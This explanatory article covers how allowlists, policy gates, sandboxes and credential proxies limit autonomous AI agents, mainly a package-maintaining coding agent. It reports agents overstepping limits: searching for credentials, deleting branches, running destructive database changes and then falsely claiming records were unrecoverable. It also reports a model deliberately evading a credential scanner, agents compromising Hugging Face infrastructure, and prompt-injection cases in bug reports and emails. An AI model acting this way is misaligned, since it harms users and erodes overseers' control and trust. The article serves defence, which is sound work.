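# Action allowlists and the separation of execution from release for autonomous AI agents

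## What an agent's action is, and why its limits are set outside the model

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, without a person directing each one. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like write files, run commands or send emails. Someone who puts an agent to work can limit it with an action allowlist, a list of actions permitted in advance, and the system refuses any action not on the list. Another approach is to separate execution from release. The agent works freely inside a closed environment, and a privileged step outside its control determines which results leave. Release includes publication, deployment, sending, payment and anything else that gives a result effect outside that environment. The two approaches are easy to combine. Both require approval from a person or program, and that approval offers little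 protection if it comes from the agent that did the work.

One example is an agent that maintains an open-source software package. It reads bug reports, which any stranger on the internet can file. It edits the code, runs the package's tests and proposes changes to the human maintainers. With the right key, it could also publish a new version to the registry, the public server from which other people's computers install the package. Most of this work does little harm if it goes wrong, but a bad release could do a lot. The steps involved when such an agent "runs the tests" show where a limit can be applied.

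### From a line of text to an effect

Strictly speaking, the model does not run them. A language model takes in text and puts out text, and a program around it does the rest. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and a coding agent named Claude Code, uses the term "agentic harness" for the tools, the context management and the execution environment that surround the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, sets out the traffic between the two as a loop. For the package agent it runs like this:

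1. The harness sends the model a request. It contains the conversation so far and a list of the tools on offer, with the arguments that each one takes.
2. The model produces its answer. If the answer includes a tool call, that call is a structured block of text with the name of a tool and its arguments, say "run tests" and the name of a test file.
3. The harness reads the block and runs the operation.
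4. The harness sends a new request, made up of the earlier messages, the model's answer and the output of the tests, again as text.
5. The cycle repeats until an answer arrives that calls for no tool, or until the model stops for some other reason, such as a limit on length.

"The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. Here, an action is one operation that the agent proposes, together with its arguments. The effect is the change in the world that follows if something carries out the proposal. Before that happens, the harness holds the proposal as a block of text. For example, a call to publish version 2.4 of the package is at first a few dozen characters in a program's memory, and if the harness discards them, the version is not published and no computer installs it.

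All the designs for limiting agents use this gap between proposal and effect. The simplest is a policy gate, a program outside the model that returns allow, ask or deny for each proposed action. A denial need not stop the work, because the harness can return the refusal as the tool's result and continue the loop.

The developer who deploys an agent does not always control the gap between the model's request and its execution. Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including web search and one form of code execution. These operations have usually finished before the developer's program receives any record of them, so a gate in that program would come too late to stop them.

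A single action can also have many effects. The short request "Run the tests" starts a program that can do whatever the operating system allows, and a gate that checks only the request cannot detect what the program does. The program therefore needs to run in a sandbox, meaning limits set by the operating system or the network on what running code can read, write or reach. Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce agent permissions to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Sandboxes mostly address the first, and policy gates can help with both.

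### Why a prompt cannot enforce a limit

The easiest way to try to keep the package agent from publishing is to write "never publish a release" in its prompt, the text that the harness puts in front of the model. This can make a publishing call less likely, perhaps much less likely. But the model receives the instruction as text, like everything else, and nothing inside the model checks each output against it and blocks the ones that violate it. Anthropic's guide to permissions in Claude Code likewise explains that the harness enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows.

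Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent breaks an instruction once in a thousand actions on average, independently each time, the chance of at least one breach in 500 actions is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. These numbers are invented, and real breaches are not independent, because an attacker will look for situations in which the instruction fails. Researchers can measure how often agents break limits that are set only in the prompt. A working gate blocks a forbidden call however likely the model is to produce it.

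Agents usually propose actions they shouldn't for ordinary reasons, according to the causes listed in Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour.

Sometimes an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch (a parallel line of work on the same code) for its own. In an example adapted from the log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt instruction to leave other people's jobs alone might well not have prevented this, because an agent that misidentifies a job as the user's can break the rule without detecting the violation.

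Overeager actions are harder to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving and no hostile reasoning precedes them. The agent understands the goal but pursues it further than the user would have approved. One agent met an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic attributes three more incidents to the same tendency: one agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and another attempted migrations on a production database.

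The remaining everyday cause is prompt injection, in which somebody plants an instruction in what the agent reads. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to set up a popular project on their machine. An attacker has added a line to the project's description telling AI systems to fetch and run a program, and the assistant may do so with the user's permissions. A stranger could leave such a line in any bug report the package agent reads. The harness resends earlier messages on each turn, so the line can still be in the model's input many steps after the agent read the report.

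Programmers prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by passing the command and the data to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that language models allow an equivalent defence against planted text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre as saying that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside a model, because "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its powers for them. The paper advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and reconsidering the use altogether if the system cannot tolerate the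 remaining risk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun reach a similar position from classical security, treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before anything executes it.

Anthropic lists one more cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own. In that March post, the company wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates each model for it before release. Its remedy for every cause is to block the action. Much of the appeal of a limit outside the model is that it can block a deletion without anyone having to determine whether it came from confusion, eagerness or a stranger's bug report.

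However, a gate with little information about a task's purpose will sometimes block a legitimate action, which is called a false denial. Prompt instructions are still useful, because an agent that has the rules in its prompt will probably propose fewer actions that the harness must block.

### Principles older than agents

Computer scientists met the problem of programs with real powers and uncertain conduct as soon as many people began to share one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial from 1975, collected eight design principles for that setting. Four of them recur throughout the design of agents:

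- Fail-safe defaults: access depends on a permission that someone has given, and the absence of a prohibition is not enough. The package agent cannot delete the project's repository, even though nobody thought to forbid it, because nobody put deletion on its list.
- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object. The gate examines the agent's four-hundredth file write just as it examined the first.
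- Least privilege: each program holds only the powers that its job requires. An agent that proposes changes and never publishes them has no key to the registry.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, a sensitive operation needs two keys instead of one. A new version goes out only after two maintainers have each confirmed it.

Richard Smith's 2012 article *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders cannot enter through it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency. Because the door is locked to the street, no one has to list the people it should keep out.

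Two entries in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary are even closer to current designs. "Confinement" means giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information, which is very nearly the separation of execution from release. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a person has a chance to judge whether the access is needed. A permission prompt in a coding agent has the same purpose.

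Separation of duties is a related rule that no single party may both prepare and authorise a sensitive operation. Under this rule, different parties must hold the two keys. If the package agent writes a change and also controls the account that approves changes, it holds both keys, even if the project formally requires two. Organisations have made the rule a formal requirement for staff, and it applies just as well to an agent that could approve its own release.

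Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had already described a mechanism that could carry out these principles. The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Earlier defences had mostly put a barrier around the machine. Anderson's panel worried about malicious users who already had legitimate accounts, and proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. The list can be pictured as a table in which each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object (a file or a device), and each cell holds the permitted operations, such as read or write.

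Anderson set three requirements for the part that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He then assessed a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running GCOS III, against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check for most of its own work, including work on a user's behalf, so the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system could not serve as the checker either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to test completely.

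The requirements carry over to agents with little change. A gate is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit the file containing its own permission rules, so Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block changes to the agent's permission configuration. Always invoking the check is hard when an agent has several routes to the same effect. Anthropic cautions that limits on Claude Code's web-fetching tool do not block network access if the agent also has an unrestricted shell. A short program that compares calls with a list can meet the size requirement, but a second language model acting as judge cannot, at least not in Anderson's sense, because nobody can test its behaviour completely. The judge can still be useful as a different kind of safeguard. The wording of the requirements survives in the current catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, which CSF Tools' *AC-25*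 reproduces. The entry is marked as not applicable in the low, moderate and high baselines, so even the strictest standard set of controls omits the reference monitor.

### Which steps reach other people

The package agent's work divides according to where its effects land.

| Step | Effect | Inside, or reaching other people? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a bug report | A stranger's text enters the conversation | Inside, though the text comes from outside |
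| Edit the code | Files change in the agent's working copy | Inside |
| Run the tests | Programs start on the agent's machine | Inside, if a sandbox keeps them there |
| Propose a change | Maintainers receive it; on a public project anyone can read it | Reaches other people, who can decline it |
| Publish a new version | Users' computers can install it | Reaches other people, and is hard to take back |

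An example configuration in Anthropic's permissions guide draws nearly the same line. It lets Claude Code run a project's scripts and commit changes (record them in the local copy) without asking, but refuses commands that begin with the instruction to push those changes to a shared server. Auto mode's defaults are slightly more permissive. They let the agent edit files inside the project without review by the classifier, the second model that judges riskier actions, because people can inspect the edits later through version control. They also let the agent push to the branch it is working on, but block pushes straight to the main branch and deployments to production. A change proposed on a side branch has left the agent's machine, but a maintainer still decides whether it reaches users.

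Running tests is the action in the table that is hard to classify. The agent may have just edited the tests, perhaps because of a stranger's report, and test code can open a network connection like any other code. A policy gate receives the same "run the tests" request whether or not the code does this, so whether the effects stay contained depends on the sandbox.

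## Action allowlists and what their entries can say

A policy gate compares each proposed action with a list, and much of what the gate can achieve depends on what the list's entries can say. The gate can be written as a function with three inputs: the name of the tool, t; the arguments that the model supplied, v; and the context, x. The context covers facts that the gate holds for itself, such as who the user is, what the agent has already done and where a piece of data came from. Each entry on an allowlist names a tool, sets a condition on v and x, and carries an answer, either allow or ask. The gate is then

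g(t, v, x) = the answer of the matching entry, or deny if no entry matches.

If two entries match and disagree, the cautious convention is that ask beats allow. "Ask" holds the action until an approver decides.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate of this form, using "defer" to mean ask. The gate first rewrites each action in a standard form, so that two requests that differ only in the order of their fields get the same answer. It denies or defers on failures, such as a missing policy or a check that times out, as well as on unlisted actions. In Fatmi's own benchmark on a single workstation, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, whereas a model may take seconds to write its next request.

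Unlike an allowlist, a blocklist denies only what matches an entry and allows everything else. This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents routinely reverse it too. Once installed, they inherit the files, credentials and network access of whoever runs them.

If an allowlist omits a safe action, somebody usually notices because the agent is denied and the work stops, whereas a dangerous action missing from a blocklist may go unnoticed until the agent takes it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users rarely spell out what is off-limits, so blocklists are likely to have such gaps. Prohibitions are still useful as exceptions inside an allowlist, as in "write any file in this folder except the release settings".

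### From the tool's name to the origin of the data

The coarsest allowlist entry is only a tool's name. An agent with "send email" on its list may send any text to anyone. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, criticises common agent frameworks for defaults that treat exposing a tool to the model as authorising its use.

An entry can also limit argument values by fixing a value exactly, restricting it to a range or requiring it to match a pattern, such as file paths that begin with the project's folder. *MetaPermit* (2026) gives a reason to judge the arguments separately from the tool. The user's task may require a retrieval tool, but an account number or web address copied from a retrieved page can direct the next call somewhere the user never intended.

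The destination is technically another argument, but it deserves its own condition because it determines whom the action affects. The same text can go to a colleague or a stranger, and the same code can go to a side branch or the main one.

An entry can also limit the number of uses, for example by allowing a single $100 payment rather than any number of them. Agents and the programs around them often retry after an error, so the gate has to recognise repeated requests. Faramesh lets each authorised action run once. When Fatmi sent it a million copies of one request from 64 parallel processes, the request never executed more than once.

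Other conditions concern earlier steps. *AgentCap* (2026) has entries that require certain information-gathering steps before a write. It also has rules that stop an agent from holding two hazardous powers at the same time. Such a rule could, for example, stop an agent that can read confidential files from also being able to send messages to outsiders.

The most fine-grained condition is on where the data in the arguments came from. If the package agent proposes to install a parsing library, it may have taken the library's name from the project's own list of dependencies or from a stranger's bug report. The tool, argument and destination are the same in both cases, and only the source of the name differs. AgentCap tracks the source with labels on individual fields of each tool's output, which its gate carries forward to later calls.

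The gate can check names and arguments from the request alone, but it needs a record of the session to check counts and earlier steps. The origin of data is much harder to check, because the data passes through the model between tools and the model's output doesn't show which input it came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds two limits beyond the single call, one on how much of a tool's output returns to the model and one on how much authority an agent can give a sub-agent.

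A list for the package agent could look like this:

| Tool | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read a bug report | The report belongs to this project | Allow |
| Read a file | The path lies inside the agent's working copy | Allow |
| Write a file | The path lies in the source or test folder of that copy | Allow |
| Run the tests | The project's fixed test command, with an existing test file as its only argument | Allow |
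| Install a library | The name and version stand in the project's dependency file | Allow |
| Install a library | Any other name or version | Ask |
| Propose a change | To a side branch of this project, after the tests have passed on the current files, at most three times per task | Allow |

Now suppose the agent proposes five actions.

1. It wants to correct a line in the parser's source code. The path lies in the source folder, so the gate allows the edit.
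2. It concludes that a test fails because of the automated release pipeline, and proposes to edit the pipeline's settings. Those lie outside both folders, so the gate denies the edit. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) asks for much the same result: permission to fix a failing test should not bring write access to the pipeline with it. If the fault really is in the pipeline, this is a false denial.
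3. It proposes its change right after the edit, without running the tests. The gate denies the proposal and returns the reason. The agent can run the tests and, if they pass, propose the change again.
4. It wants to install a library that a bug report recommends. The dependency file does not contain the name, so the gate asks a maintainer. This works only because the agent cannot write to the dependency file, which sits outside the two folders.
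5. It tries to publish version 2.4. No entry mentions publishing, and the gate denies the call.

### The closed vocabulary and its theorem

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, formalise an action allowlist as a "finite action calculus". It consists of a finite set 𝒜 of action types, a type system for their parameters, a set of policy conditions, and an authorisation function σ that maps an action, its parameters and the context to allow or deny. User confirmation is a separate action on which other actions can depend, rather than a third "ask" outcome of σ.

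One example is a research assistant whose model can propose only to retrieve, read or summarise documents, write to memory, send email or declassify information, all in a fixed syntax. A checker outside the model evaluates σ, and if the result is "allow", a trusted adapter translates the action into the actual tool call. Under one sample policy, an assistant that has just read something untrusted may not read confidential material unless the user confirms the step.

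According to the theorem about this gate, if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can cause the execution of an action that is outside 𝒜 or for which σ returns deny. Bhattarai and Vu define "correctly implemented" by three conditions.

An allowlist check is deterministic, so the same action in the same context always gets the same answer. An attacker can't get a refused action approved by repeating the request, as they might with a judge whose answers vary randomly.

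The theorem assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the gate. If even one tool has another route to the outside, the theorem does not cover anything that takes that route. The adapter must also carry out the same action that the checker approved.

σ should not contain a language model. Persuasive text may change what the model proposes, but it cannot sway a program that compares fields with rules. The context needs the same protection. MetaPermit, for instance, applies deterministic rules to five attributes of each call, but a language model fills in those attributes, including whether the action is risky and whether the arguments fit the user's goal. If the model misreads the situation, the rules can get the wrong input.

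The conclusion follows almost immediately from these premises, because a call that must receive "allow" before it runs cannot run if it received "deny". The theorem is useful mainly as a checklist for engineers, since if a forbidden call succeeds, one of the premises has failed.

Here "finite" refers to the number of action types. An email's body can be any text, so the assistant could still send a practically unlimited number of different emails.

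Bhattarai and Vu state that the guarantee covers authorisation, not safety in general. σ enforces whatever rules it is given. If the package agent's list had an entry for publishing, the theorem would still hold when the agent published a disastrous release. The theorem also doesn't limit false denials, since a gate that refuses every action satisfies it. Bhattarai and Vu propose targets of fewer than 5% wrongly blocked actions and less than 10% loss in task success, but these are goals for future tests, not results.

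### Progent: policies that can shrink by themselves

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy language for tool calls. A policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, check membership in a list or match a text pattern. Forbid rules take effect first, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. A blocked call can end the run, go to the user for a decision or, as in the published tests, return an error message with an instruction to try something else.

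A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may revise it as the agent learns more. Because this puts a model back into the process, Progent limits the damage by comparing each new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows, meaning those that match at least one allow rule and no forbid rule. A revision P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion otherwise. To tell which it is, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions on numbers, text and other values can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, the revision takes effect automatically. An expansion needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore shrink but not grow, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

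In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes permissions to read mail, look up the account and post, and the solver reports an expansion. Once the agent has found the account's name, the model limits posts to that recipient, a narrowing that needs no approval. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the model follows it and adds a permission to send email, the solver reports another expansion, and the approver can refuse.

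Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, office and Slack tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the legitimate tools. When people wrote the rules using additional knowledge of the tools, the rate fell to zero.

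However, the approver accepted every expansion in both tests. Shi and colleagues chose this to imitate a careless user, so monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the main results. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before reading anything untrusted. With that policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a reviewer would have had fairly little to read.

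The tests also suggest that an allowlist of tool names alone is too coarse. AgentDojo includes a simpler defence of this kind, in which a model picks the tools for a task in advance and removes the rest. It blocked more legitimate work than Progent and let more attacks through. An entry without arguments must either allow every use of a tool or remove it. For the same task, the first can let an attack through and the second can block legitimate work.

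*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make errors when they write such policies by hand, and that the automatic updates still depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver addresses much of the second problem, provided that somebody reviews the expansions. The main tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models resist planted instructions better on their own, so Progent reduces their attack rates by less in absolute terms. For Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

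### CaMeL: permissions that follow the data

Progent's rules apply to the values in a call, but a value that looks harmless can come from an untrusted source. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, tracks where data comes from. A model writes a plan for the task as a small program in a restricted version of Python, based only on the user's request, so nothing the agent reads later can add a step. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against the origin of the data in its arguments. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), this catches cases that a sandbox cannot. If a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a planted instruction can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible-looking email.

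The package agent's plan might be "read the report, extract the name of the faulty file, open that file". A malicious report can change which file name the agent extracts, but it cannot add "publish a new version" to the plan. If the report is private and describes a security flaw, its text stays labeled private, so a rule can stop the agent from copying it into a public proposal.

CaMeL replaces the loop in which the model decides each step after seeing the last result, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues criticize CaMeL for changing the agent's architecture and reducing the number of tasks it completes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that even restricted Python keeps features that make it difficult to prove in advance where data will flow.

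In the example of Alice's to-do list, the user asks the agent to follow instructions in an email, so the request alone does not determine the steps. Progent starts with narrow permissions and expands them with approval, while a system that derives all authority from the request has to stop and ask the user.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues observe in *PAuth* that web authorisation today grants use of an operation such as "transfer", even when the user's task implies only "transfer $100 to Bob". PAuth treats the task itself as the permission and ties each argument value to its source. Its benchmark, described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), has 100 user tasks and 634 adversarial calls. It includes vague tasks, such as "read this file and follow the instructions", alongside versions that state the details. PAuth should permit the calls for the detailed version and refer those for the vague version to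 the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that deriving permissions from a task can itself be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include requests beyond what the user meant.

AgentCap falls between these designs. It keeps the ordinary agent loop, as Progent does, and adds labels for origin, but people write its policies for each domain beforehand. AgentCap's developers wrote the policies for the AgentDojo test from the tool descriptions and user tasks, then froze them before the runs. None of the rules mentions the wording of any attack.

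It is uncertain how much of this carries over to the package agent. AgentDojo's tasks involve bank transfers, hotel bookings and calendars. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* notes that nobody has tested these separation designs and runtime policy checks in software repositories, where ordinary documentation contains many real commands that an agent may need to run.

### Who writes the list

People can write an allowlist in advance, then read, debate and test it before any agent runs. But one list has to serve many tasks, so it either permits far more than any single task needs or fits one task closely and obstructs the others. *Permission Denied* (2026) gives an idea of how much general restrictions can hinder agents. It tested 12 coding agents under security policies modelled on those of large companies, such as restricted network access and read-only files. Under the strictest policy, the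 worst-affected agent's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and costs rose by as much as 167.3%. Blocked agents seldom stopped early and tended to continue until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer.

Alternatively, a model can write a list for each task, most safely before the agent has read anything from outside. *MasDrift* (2026) uses a separate model that reads only the user's request and the public descriptions of the tools. For each tool, this model records a permitted scope and whether the original request is enough to allow its use, further approval is needed, or the tool stays off. In one version of the design, an agent that delegates work passes the policy along with the task, and each handover can narrow the policy but never widen it. A single policy for the whole task would not allow this narrowing. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) identifies this as a gap in current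 coding agents, because two agents on the same task cannot have different powers.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests whether current models write good allowlists. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic terminal tasks. (PAuth has a different benchmark with the same name.) For each task, the model receives the instruction and the environment, and must state which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions, and test programs checked whether the task could still succeed under each policy and whether an attack could.

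Frontier models often wrote policies that left out files the task needed while granting access to sensitive files it never used. More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own type of failure instead of fixing the problem. The resulting policies were either too broad, which left files exposed, or so strict that they broke easily.

The paper's explanation is that a single answer has to both find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one. Its remedy separates the two jobs. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need, then checks each entry and removes those it cannot justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and lowered attack success for every model tested.

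Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the apparent conflict with Progent's results, where a model's first policy already stopped most attacks. A bank transfer needs a few tools with clear descriptions, while running one test in a terminal can touch configuration files, caches and libraries that the request doesn't mention. The package agent's work is more like running the test, so AuthBench is likely the better guide to it.

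Another difficulty with asking a person or model for the smallest sufficient list is that there may be several. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant permits only part of what it permits. Of the tasks Xu generated from the table for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and cloud services, 29.8% to 33.3% had two or more minimal grants, none of which contained another. The share was 3.2% for tasks built from Google's resources.

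One of the Google cases concerns reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, a database service. A BigQuery permission covers 286 operations in 10 services, and some of those operations change data. A general read-only permission covers 565 operations in 27 services. A company that fears damage would choose the read-only permission, while one that fears leaks might prefer the BigQuery permission because it covers fewer operations and services.

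Xu then had six frontier models choose from pools of minimal and larger grants, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Xu also scored the grants on four measures of risk: total operations, operations that write, services reached and administrative powers. In 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on every measure. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The choice is partly a judgement about which harm matters more, and an approver who is shown only one proposed permission can't see that judgement.

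Testing can identify entries to cut from an existing allowlist. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) checks the permissions requested in the rule files that coding agents read from a project. It removes one permission at a time and reruns the same task in a sandbox tightened to match. If the result still passes its functional tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

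People and models can also share the work of writing policies. Progent accepts fixed general policies from an organisation, a developer or a user, and applies them before the policy that the model writes for the task. The model's policy cannot allow an action that a general policy forbids. For the package agent, the maintainers could forbid publishing in a general policy, and a model could choose which folders to allow for each bug.

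### What a correct list still lets through

Some entries are so broad that they let an agent bypass the rest of the list. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) notes that most agents receive a tool's full set of permissions, such as read and write access to the entire file system. An entry for a shell or a Python interpreter is broader still, because its argument is a program that can do the work of tools left off the list. Bhattarai and Vu reply that a closed vocabulary can grow to cover any legitimate use but should not include unbounded, free-form execution. That works for an assistant that books hotels, but a coding agent has to run code it has just written. For such an agent, the entry "run the tests" permits arbitrary code and still needs a sandbox.

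A permitted action can also carry harmful content. For example, the package agent may propose a change that contains a security hole. Bhattarai and Vu accept that a user with permission to send email can send a harmful email. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions of the task, such as a planted text that persuades an agent to prefer one seller's product among several valid options. Conditions on origin help when the harm is moving secret data to the wrong place. They do nothing about a flaw that the agent introduces by itself, because all of the content has a legitimate origin, so somebody has to examine the content to find the flaw.

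OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a problem that affects even lists whose entries are all narrow and sensible. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a credential. The model then achieved the same thing through steps the scanner did not recognise, and stated in its reasoning that it was getting round the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve.

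A gate that ignores the agent's history allows permitted actions in any order and combination. Denying by default doesn't stop a harmful sequence if every step in it is on the allowlist. A gate that takes history into account can block some of these sequences, as AgentCap does by forbidding certain pairs of actions and requiring that some actions follow others. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) compared a plain list of tools, a check on the resources used so far, and a fuller check that traces each call back to the authority the workflow started with. The fuller check caught cases that the two simpler ones missed even when combined, though the test workload was built around the patterns its rules address. Such rules also depend on someone foreseeing the dangerous combination, just as a blocklist depends on someone foreseeing the dangerous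 action.

OpenAI responded with a new monitor that follows the whole course of the work and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. This is the company's assessment of its own system, and such a monitor gives no guarantee like the theorem's. Bhattarai and Vu do not claim a guarantee for sequences of actions either. They concede that no program can decide in general whether an arbitrary series of actions is safe, so they recommend conservative lists, which refuse some legitimate actions.

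## Where the list is enforced, and what enforcement achieves

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem holds only if every action passes through the gate, and no single gate covers every action of a coding agent. The harness handles the agent's tool calls, but the programs those calls start deal directly with the operating system, the network and outside services. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, therefore allows the reference monitor to consist of several enforcement points, as long as together they cover every security-relevant action.

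The paper also describes a "semantic gap" between policies and the places that can enforce them. People state a policy in terms of purposes, such as "don't publish anything", while the lower levels of a computer system handle files and connections. A check close to where an action takes effect is hard to bypass but has little information about the action's purpose.

### Four places to check an action

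The harness, the program around the model, has the most information about an action's purpose. It holds the user's request, the earlier steps and the exact call, so it can block the package agent's proposed change if the tests haven't passed. But some code never goes through the harness. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* give the example of a pipeline whose own code contacts the university's course software. That contact isn't a tool call, so the harness's permission rules don't apply to it.

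An operating-system sandbox can cover such code, along with the package agent's tests and every program they start. It checks which files each process opens or changes, however the command was worded. But it has no information about the task. According to the slides, the kernel (the core of the operating system) "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one". *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces task-specific rules at this level, excludes harm that consists only of a message, because such a message leaves no trace the operating system can observe.

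A sandbox also covers only what runs inside it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examined a setup meant to keep part of a research program's code away from a coding agent. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules, not the sandbox. The paper warns that a refusal by one mechanism doesn't show that the file is out of reach through the other. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about helper tools outside the sandbox, and notes that running the whole agent inside a sandbox, as the NemoClaw system does, removes most of the problem.

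Some coding agents have no sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. Google's Gemini CLI used the operating system's isolation, Claude Code had a sandbox that users had to switch on, and OpenCode relied on permission rules alone.

A firewall or proxy at the network boundary checks the destination of each connection against a list, regardless of which program opened the connection. The destination reveals little about what is being sent. If the package agent needs the project's code-hosting site, that site has to be on the list, and a proxy that checks only destinations will let the agent send a stolen key there as well as a bug fix.

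An allowed destination may also have wider access than the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were working on internal evaluations with some model-level safeguards switched off. Their sandboxes restricted direct connections but let them reach a shared software package service. That service could make outside requests on their behalf, and its shared storage let separate runs communicate. The paper treats this as a failure of complete mediation rather than proof that containment is hopeless, but acknowledges that containment is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

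The remaining place to enforce the list is the service that holds the credentials. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare, a small proxy beside each agent holds all the keys. The agent sends requests without a key, and the proxy applies limits on destination, size and frequency before adding the key and forwarding them. An attacker who takes over the agent can still use the proxy, but cannot copy the keys and use them elsewhere. The service in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) also checks each requested change against an authorised contract and the system's current state before carrying it out. Neither design can stop an action that needs no key, such as deleting a local file.

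UT Austin's slides describe an incident in which this separation was missing. In July 2025, the company SaaStr was building software with an agent on the coding platform Replit. SaaStr had repeatedly told the agent to freeze the code, but one credential gave access to both the development and production systems. The agent ran a destructive change on the live database and erased records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly claimed that the records could not be restored.

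### Command text and file writes

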